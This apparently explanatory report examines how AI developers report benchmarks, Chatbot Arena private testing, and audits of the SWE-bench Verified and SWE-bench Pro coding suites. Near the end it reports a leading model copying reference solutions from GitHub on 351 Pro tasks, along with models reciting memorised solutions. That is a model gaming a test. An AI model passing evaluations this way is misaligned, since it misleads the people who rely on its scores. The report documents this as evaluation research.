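*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements. The most popular, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed. A buyer comparing models from two developers may therefore find few suites for which both published a score.

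Developers described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. Others called it a test of reasoning or of "cost-efficient intelligence". Developers reported their own models' results on 36 benchmarks that they had fully or partly created.

Developers kept using a benchmark after its faults were known. More than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam came after reviewers published doubts about its chemistry and biology answers. Popularity is therefore weak evidence of quality, although it makes up nearly a third of the Benchmark Health Index.

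Selective reporting can make one of two equally good models look better. Suppose models X and Y are equally good, but the gap between their scores varies by chance from suite to suite, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If X's developer runs 40 suites and publishes the 10 that favour X most, X will appear to lead by nearly 4 points on average. Baack and colleagues didn't have developers' unpublished results, so they couldn't measure how often this happens.

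Singh and colleagues examined data on 2 million Chatbot Arena votes and 243 models, and found that some developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best one. Meta tested 27 private versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

To measure the benefit of multiple entries, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. With that much error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above their average by luck alone.

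Real differences between versions would raise the best score further, and that part of the increase could reflect a better model. The total effect is unclear from the paper's simulations, since one passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and another gives about 50 points from 20. If the leaderboard kept collecting votes after a model's release, the part of the model's score due to luck would shrink.

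Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their view of the site's policies. They recommended that the site publish every result permanently and limit the number of private versions. The company can apply the same rule to its suppliers by asking how many versions they tested and requesting all the scores.

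### Comparing scores with results in real use

The most direct test of a benchmark's validity is whether models that score better also do better in real use. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that researchers rarely validate benchmarks against the results people expect them to predict. Of the studies described here, only three compare automated scores with outcomes outside a test, and only one of those uses the scores to compare models.

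*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how Microsoft developed a model that suggests code changes while a programmer types. The team scored candidate models on internal benchmarks and tested 24 of them in live experiments, four of which it stopped early. It randomly assigned users to the new or existing system and measured how often they accepted or dismissed suggestions and how much of the suggested code they kept.

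After adjusting for the number of comparisons, the team found no statistically significant association between benchmark scores and live results. This doesn't show that the benchmarks were useless. With 20 candidates, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.44 to be significant even without that adjustment. The team had also used benchmarks to choose which candidates to test, and removing weak candidates reduces the correlation among the rest.

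The final model shows how a benchmark can miss what matters to users. On the benchmark, it filled in several lines of code with 82.3% accuracy, up from 75.9% for the previous editing model alone. But in live use, users kept 13.27% fewer characters of suggested code after 30 seconds than they did with the existing system, which also had a separate model for completing code. When the team also changed how the editor displayed suggestions, which the benchmark didn't test, the drop was only 3.25% and no longer statistically significant.

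*A/B Agent* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for an AI judge. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored business strategies, and its overall scores correlated at 0.668 with the strategies' results in live experiments. Its correctness scores correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.742. Because the judge scored strategies, these results don't show that it could choose between AI models. In the third study, Hardy and Kim's work on teaching, AI ratings were often at odds with what students learned.

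Other researchers have made test questions more like real requests, which is cheaper than measuring outcomes. *RealSWE* (2026) replaced detailed programming tasks with the shorter, vaguer requests that users tend to write. Models lost 10.3% to 16.2% of their original scores, and their ranking changed. Buyers who relied on the original ranking would have chosen a more expensive model that was not measurably better on the realistic requests.

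*UXBench* (2026) used requests on which AI assistants often fail. Models scored 45.9% on average, compared with 69.1% to 84.1% on three popular evaluators, but their ranking was broadly similar. Realistic requests lowered scores in both studies but clearly changed the ranking in only one, so buyers can't assume that an ordinary suite will rank models correctly for their own users.

Patel (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, proposes judging evaluations by how well their rankings predict rankings on new data, and cites competitions where rankings changed between public and hidden tests. Predicting rankings on new data would make a suite more credible, but if that data came from another test, the result wouldn't show that customers benefit.

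The insurance company could measure an outcome itself. After ruling out models that make serious errors, it could randomly send each customer a letter written by X or Y and count how many call to ask what the letter means. If 8% call about Y's letters and 10% about X's, about 3,200 letters from each model would give the company an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This would take little staff time, but it would add only one verified comparison to the records of A, B and C. A clear letter that gives the wrong reason for a decision might prompt few calls, so staff would still need to check some letters for accuracy.

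## A case history: two coding benchmarks adopted and withdrawn

OpenAI has twice adopted a coding benchmark and later dropped it. It explained its reasons each time, so it is unusually easy to reconstruct what anyone could have known at each decision.

### From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified

Both benchmarks follow the design of SWE-bench, a 2023 suite of bug reports and change requests from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI agent gets a description of a problem and the project's code as it stood before programmers made a change. The agent writes a *patch*, a set of edits to the code. Software then runs the project's own tests, which the agent never sees, on the edited code.

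Programmers wrote each of these tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can reject a different fix that works equally well. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a test that requires a warning to use the exact wording the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent can't read.

To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of them. Three developers rated each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to reject it. This process removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new suite, up from 16% on the original. OpenAI released Verified in August 2024 and warned that some of the tasks were probably in models' training data, because the tasks were public.

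Ten months later, Brand and Denain estimated for Epoch AI that 5% to 10% of the tasks were still faulty (*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, 2025). Five leading systems had failed the same 85 tasks. Brand and Denain checked 40 of these and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applied to all 85, that rate gives about 30 faulty tasks, or 6% of the suite. The 10% figure assumes the same rate among tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved.

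### The February 2026 audit

In the six months to February 2026, the top score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the suite caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the suite, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82. Most of the faulty tasks had tests that required particular implementation details or checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention.

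Those 82 tasks are about 16% of the suite, not counting any faulty ones among the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit. If no model could pass the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the leading models were already close to that.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description didn't explicitly ask for. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce exact details of some task descriptions or original fixes.

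OpenAI's 59.4% is well above the 35% that Brand and Denain found, and chance doesn't easily explain the gap. Brand and Denain examined tasks that five systems had all failed, which should mean more faults. OpenAI's reviewers probably applied a stricter standard or noticed more faults. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, its page of results for the suite, now carries the label "Flawed" but still repeats the estimate of 5% to 10%.

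Others also still trusted Verified after the audit. Two weeks later, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) described a study in which software maintainers reviewed AI-written patches. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed Verified's tests, partly because people had screened those tests, but OpenAI had just found dozens of tasks whose tests reject correct patches.

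### What prior Pro deserved

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 projects. The average reference solution changes 107 lines of code in four files. Deng and colleagues took the public tasks from projects whose licences they expected would keep the code out of commercial training data.

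Like SWE-bench, Pro takes its tests from past changes to each project. Its developers tried to prevent unfair failures by adding written requirements and, where necessary, the names that the tests expected. When they removed this extra text, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Vaguer tasks are harder in any case, but the size of the drop suggests that one missing requirement could easily cause a correct solution to fail.

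OpenAI had tested Pro for contamination and found fewer and milder cases than on Verified. It called Pro "not perfect" but did not report checking its tests or descriptions. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a user had already reported publicly in 2025 that Pro's test environments contained later changes to the projects, including the solutions. The Center for AI Safety also adopted Pro. It announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its dashboard would track the benchmark, and noted that developers were moving to it from Verified.

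Someone estimating in February 2026 what share of Pro's tasks were broken could have started from the nearest precedent, Verified, where at least 16% of tasks were faulty even though three people had approved each one. Pro's written requirements were a reason to expect fewer faults, but its tasks were also longer, so the tests could require more details and more of them might be faulty.

A Beta(2,8) prior on the share of broken tasks would have been reasonable. Its mean is 20%, and it carries only as much weight as ten audited tasks. It gives a 77% chance that more than 10% of the tasks were broken and a 25% chance that more than 27% were. Under that prior, finding that 30% of the tasks were broken would have been disappointing but not surprising.

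A sensible prior is easy to pick in hindsight, but a small audit would have made the choice less important. Suppose reviewers checked 50 random tasks and recognised every fault. If 30% of all the tasks were broken, they would find about 15 broken ones, give or take 3, and would find at least ten 96% of the time. If only 10% were broken, they would find at least ten about 2% of the time.

Finding 15 would have raised the estimate from 20% to 28%. A starting estimate of 7.5%, based on Epoch AI's figure for Verified and given the same weight, would have risen to 26%.

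One reviewer could have checked 50 of Pro's tasks in only about 100 hours, given that the engineers who later reviewed its suspicious tasks for Dan and colleagues spent about two hours on each. OpenAI might still have recommended Pro after a bad result, because leading models had already memorised parts of Verified, but it could at least have published the error rate with the recommendation.

### The July 2026 audit

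OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, a date given in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains the audit behind the decision. An automated filter went through the 731 public tasks, looking at descriptions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Two reviews then covered those 286:

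- AI agents examined each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which often settles what an ambiguous description means. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review counted 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the suite.
- Five software engineers judged each task from its description, tests and reference solution before they looked at the filter's analysis. This review counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

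Much of the difference concerns tests that check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in about 69 tasks, compared with about 30 in the agents' review. Without those tasks, the totals would be about 180 and 170.

OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two results. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. If 5% of those were also broken, both results would rise by 3 percentage points.

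Broken tasks could raise scores as well as lower them. OpenAI notes that the top score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means the model passed about 587 tasks, but the agents counted only 531 sound tasks and the engineers 482. The top model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Tests that check too little could explain up to 30 of these passes by the agents' count, or 69 by the engineers'. On the rest, the model may have guessed the missing details, remembered them or found the solution. Dan and colleagues describe a leading model that copied reference solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 tasks. When they blocked GitHub, the model passed only 237 of those tasks.

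Starting from 23.3% also exaggerates the rise. That figure matches GPT-5's score at medium effort in runs that Deng and colleagues capped at $2 each. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under the same cap but 41.8% in the paper's main results, where the best model reached 43.6%.

OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it had an interest in which ones people used. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests a possible strategic motive for dropping Verified, since contamination can make rivals look better. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. It points out that OpenAI released its overall finding on Pro but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't check the 30% figure directly.

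A later review by people with the opposite interest reached a similar figure. Dan and colleagues, who include one of Pro's lead developers, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%) for a second version. But 247 of those changes mainly dealt with grading software or test environments, and a few only reworded a description. As with FrontierMath, the total depends on what counts as a fault. Unstated requirements, contradictions and inadequate tests account for 190 tasks, or 26%.

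### Comparing the two audits

The headline rate for Verified, 59.4%, is a share of the tasks that engineers examined, while the rate for Pro, about 30%, is a share of the whole suite. The gap between them therefore doesn't mean Verified is twice as bad.

| | Verified | Pro, agents' review | Pro, engineers' review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the suite | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Tasks examined | 138 | 286 | 286 |
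| Tasks found broken | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Share of examined tasks | 59.4% | 70% | 87% |
| Share of the whole suite | at least 16% | 27.4% | 34.1% |

Pro looks worse on both measures, but even this comparison is uncertain. OpenAI chose which Verified tasks to audit because o3 often failed them, which is a poor way to find tests that are too easy to pass. Leaving out tasks with overly easy tests lowers Pro's rate of broken tasks to 23% or 25%. Verified would match this if about 11% of its 362 unaudited tasks were also broken.

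*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied one method to both suites. AI agents wrote extra tests for each task's stated or implied requirements and kept only those that the reference solution passed. The agents' tests were then run on GPT-5.6 patches that had passed the official tests. They exposed a violated requirement in 7.6% of these patches on Verified and 29.2% on Pro. These figures measure wrongly accepted patches, not broken tasks, and Pro's longer descriptions contain more requirements to violate. Even so, they provide better evidence than the two headline rates do that Pro's tests were weaker.

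Three reviewers per task did not make Verified sound, and a leading laboratory's recommendation of Pro did not mean that anyone had audited it, so neither guarantees that a suite is reliable. But this one history can't show how often replacements for failed benchmarks also fail. Estimating that would require a list of replacements that included the successful ones, which attract less attention. The two failures also aren't independent, because both suites reuse tests from past code changes and OpenAI audited both.

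### Using flawed suites for rankings

Despite its faults, Pro could distinguish models that were far apart. In Deng and colleagues' main results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43.6% and the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B scored 16.2%. If 30% of the tasks were broken, faults could explain that gap only if Sonnet 4.5 passed more than nine in ten of the broken tasks and GPT-OSS failed nearly all of them. Claude Sonnet 4 scored less than a point below Sonnet 4.5, and faults could easily have created that gap of about seven tasks.

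Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, defends benchmarks built from public data by arguing that scores near zero at first show that models don't memorise the answers (Press, 2026). Low initial scores are good evidence about the first models tested, but weaker evidence about later ones, which may have seen more copies of the solutions. OpenAI found models that could recite some of these solutions.

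Copied solutions can also distort rankings. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with another suite, DeepSWE, in its coding index in mid-June, three weeks before OpenAI's audit. The firm dropped Pro because some models had copied solutions from projects' histories. After the change, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, which had scored only 31 on Pro, rose from 65 to 76 on the index and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

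The new order isn't necessarily right. Yao and colleagues found violated requirements in 43.5% of the passing patches they checked on DeepSWE, a higher rate than on Pro. The two rates don't show which suite is worse, because the DeepSWE patches came from a different mix of models, but DeepSWE needs an audit as much as Pro did.

Repairing a suite can keep it useful to some buyers. On the second version of Pro, the best system solves 99.4% of the tasks, and Dan and colleagues say that small differences among the leading systems don't reflect ability. Scores for open-weight, smaller and cheaper systems still range from 87.2% to 97.5%, so the repaired suite can help a company choose among those.
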